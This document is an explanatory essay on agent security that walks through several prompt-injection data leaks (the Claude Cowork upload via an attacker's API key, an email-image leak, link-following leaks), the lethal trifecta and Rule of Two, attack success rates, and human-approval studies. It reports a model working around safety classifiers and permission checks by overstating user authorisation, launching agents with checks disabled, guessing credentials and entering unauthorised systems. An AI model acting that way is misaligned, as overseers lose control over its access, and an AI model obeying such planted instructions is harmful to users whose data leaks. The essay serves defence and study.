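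For some tasks, nobody can define a narrow scope in advance. An agent investigating an outage may need logs from any machine in the company, then permission to change whichever one turns out to be faulty. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because its developers get more done that way. It would have rejected the idea a year before it described its containment methods. The agent could instead request each permission when it needs it, as Semgrep proposed, but then someone has to judge every request.

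A scope also permits whole kinds of action, but whether an action does harm often depends on the particular case. An agent that clears out abandoned training jobs must be able to delete training jobs, and a list of permitted commands can't distinguish an abandoned job from one that a colleague still needs. The owner can limit the damage by capping the number of deletions per hour or keeping deleted jobs recoverable for a week, but the agent can still delete the wrong job.

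People also don't keep scopes narrow when doing so is inconvenient. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written their own rules letting commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

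### Harmless permissions that do harm together

An agent can leak files through an email to its own user, even though nobody else receives the message. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how researchers did this in May 2026 with Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent, which could email its user without approval. The attack also relied on email programs that display images from outside websites and on OneDrive's ability to create download links that work without a login. After a successful prompt injection, the user only had to open the agent's message for the attacker to receive links for downloading the files.

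A reviewer considering any one of these permissions alone would have had little reason to refuse it. Reviewing the combinations takes much more work, because an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A twenty-first permission adds 20 more pairs and 190 more groups of three.

Often nobody can do that review, because the MCP standard encourages users to connect tools from different makers, and each maker knows only its own tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that companies usually fix such leaks in their own products quickly but can't protect users who combine tools themselves. In the GitHub attack that Ntousakis examined, a single MCP server was enough to leak data, because it could read strangers' issues, access private repositories and publish the result.

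Permission to read web pages can also let information out. Claude's chat service limited which addresses Claude could open, but let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. A website's owner can see which links a visitor follows, and a choice among 26 links can reveal about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used this to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches.

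### How files left Claude Cowork

The clearest published case of misuse within scope is the Claude Cowork leak. Cowork's virtual machine could open only the folders its user had selected, and a proxy allowed outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's API.

The attack, which PromptArmor disclosed in January 2026, required a malicious file in the user's folder and an Anthropic account belonging to the attacker. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to that account. According to Anthropic, Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy let the upload through because the service was on its list of allowed destinations.

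None of the protections for the user's credentials failed. The attack supplied a key, so the attacker didn't need to steal one. The virtual machine also worked as designed, since Claude read only files the user had chosen to share.

Anthropic concluded that its approved list, which it had thought of as a filter on destinations, is better understood as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach at each address. The designers approved an address so that Cowork could contact Claude's model, but this also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account.

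Anthropic's fix, the session-token check described earlier, runs in a second proxy inside the virtual machine and rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests, while requests that come from inside the virtual machine can be identified there.

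This closes the hole at one address, but any other address on a list may have functions of its own, and checking them takes knowledge of each service. Willison describes similar failures in two other products, whose lists approved addresses without restricting who could receive data there. Google's coding tool Antigravity approved by default a site where anyone can create a page and collect the requests sent to it. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received data about sales contacts from the company's agent. Salesforce then corrected its list and restricted the links its agent can produce.

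### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The Cowork agent had all three. Since nobody knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction, Willison advises removing at least one of these features.

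Outside communication is usually the easiest to restrict. Willison welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that hold even if someone manipulates the model. Planted text can still make an answer wrong, and users lose some functions. OpenAI recommends the mode for people at higher risk. Willison observes that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

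The trifecta covers only theft of data. An agent that can't send anything out might still delete a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover such damage. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

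If a task needs all three, the agent must not work without a person's approval or another reliable check on its actions. Meta describes three hypothetical agents that satisfy the rule.

| Agent | What it can do freely | How its designers restrict the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources supplied |
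| Research assistant | Read any website and fill in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins and with little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Access and change production systems | A filter removes text by untrusted authors |

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a task. It might first read the web, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens the company's internal systems.

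The documentation agent fits the rule if it has no access to private repositories, because it only needs to read strangers' text and file issues. An email assistant is a much worse fit, because people want it to read messages from anyone, search old correspondence and send replies. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit some valuable uses, such as background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Designs such as CaMeL are meant to keep all three properties by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions.

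Untrusted text is also hard to keep out. After the February 2026 phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. A filter that checked only the author would have accepted the message because a trusted colleague had posted it. The staff added a marker string so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

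Memory can also undermine the rule, because Meta applies it to each session separately. An agent might read a planted instruction in a session without private data and save it in its notes. A later session could then load those notes alongside private data. Each session satisfies the rule, but the two together have all three properties. Anthropic expects this kind of poisoning to become a greater threat as agents keep more information between sessions. To rely on the rule, an owner would have to treat the agent's notes as untrusted.

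### How often attacks succeed now

These restrictions would matter less if planted instructions rarely worked. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives newer figures than those quoted earlier for Opus 4.7. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios, trying to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

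| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from another developer | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most models from other developers | – | – | 24–53% |

These rates for the newest Claude model in the test are low, but an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would expect to hijack about one agent.

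The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the tests. With 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger version of this attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.9% on Opus 5. When Anthropic added probes that look for planted instructions in tool results, the rates fell to 12.8% and 18.2%. With the probes in place, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and in all 40 on Opus 5.

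Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair, because real attackers don't usually know the exact task and would risk detection by making hundreds of attempts. The test still shows how much the results depend on the attacker, and it exposed a weakness outside the newest model. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking.

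Other safeguards can lower the rates further. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automated reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%. The result is also weak evidence about kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

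Within weeks, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, also reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Later models may resist attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

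Models have become much harder to hijack with known attacks, but an attacker can keep looking for new ones, and the owner of a valuable system can't assume the next attack will resemble those in the last benchmark. Willison therefore considers even 99% protection a failing grade in security.

### A model with aims of its own

The Rule of Two deals with harm that begins with untrusted text. A model that pursued its own aims could do harm without planted instructions and without stealing a key it was already allowed to use. To weaken a program's security, it could submit a flawed change through the same broker that handles its honest work, and the broker would attach a valid credential.

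Hiding the key from the model would still prevent the model from using it after the owner shut the model down. Until then, the model could misuse the key through requests that looked ordinary. A cap on payments or a folder without delete permission would limit the damage whatever the motive. The model could still spread its actions over many days to stay below a daily cap, so the owner would also need to check their combined effect.

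Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, found rare instances of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. The overstated authorisations matter most for a broker's designer. A broker shouldn't accept the agent's word that the user has agreed, and Hartman's draft sensibly ignores the agent's stated reasons when deciding on a request.

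Training can also teach a model to look for access. Some of the computer-use environments Anthropic used to train Mythos 5.1 accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and related behaviour appeared in environments outside that training. Anthropic removed the affected environments from future training. In 2026, agents under test also entered outside systems that nobody had given them access to.

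How much a later model might conceal is hard to predict. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The test doesn't measure whether the model would choose to hide such tasks, but an owner who relies on spotting suspicious requests should take the result seriously.

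### Asking a person first

When an agent needs broad access, designers often require a person to approve each action. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests in the Anthropic figures quoted earlier, and 97% in newer figures the company published in August 2026. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

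In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

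The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have taken more care with their own code, since a mistake in the study couldn't harm them. Still, the gap is very large, and adding human review to auto mode would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

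Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about a whole plan than about a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single requests, though some probably just wanted a different plan. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. This suggests that agents should ask less often, and mainly about decisions a person can judge. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked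 network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%.

Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run code before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

Automated review still misses some attacks. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Willison doubts that any automated reviewer can catch a normal-looking instruction to install a helper program that turns out to be malicious. A person reading the command would have the same problem. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

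### What isolation hides from the defenders

Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software couldn't detect what was happening inside it. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the software out, so all the agent's work appears as one opaque process.

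Anthropic's remedy lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards. These help with investigations but, as Anthropic acknowledges, don't replace live monitoring. A company could put a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained full control of that machine might be able to switch the monitor off.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic gave up some isolation by moving the MCP servers that run on the user's computer out of Cowork's virtual machine. They were harder to audit there and broke when the virtual machine was updated. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow, as they would with other software.

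Even a complete log may not reveal misuse that stays within the agent's permissions. If planted text leads an agent to send data through an approved tool, the log records a successful request with a valid credential. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and still misses some attacks.
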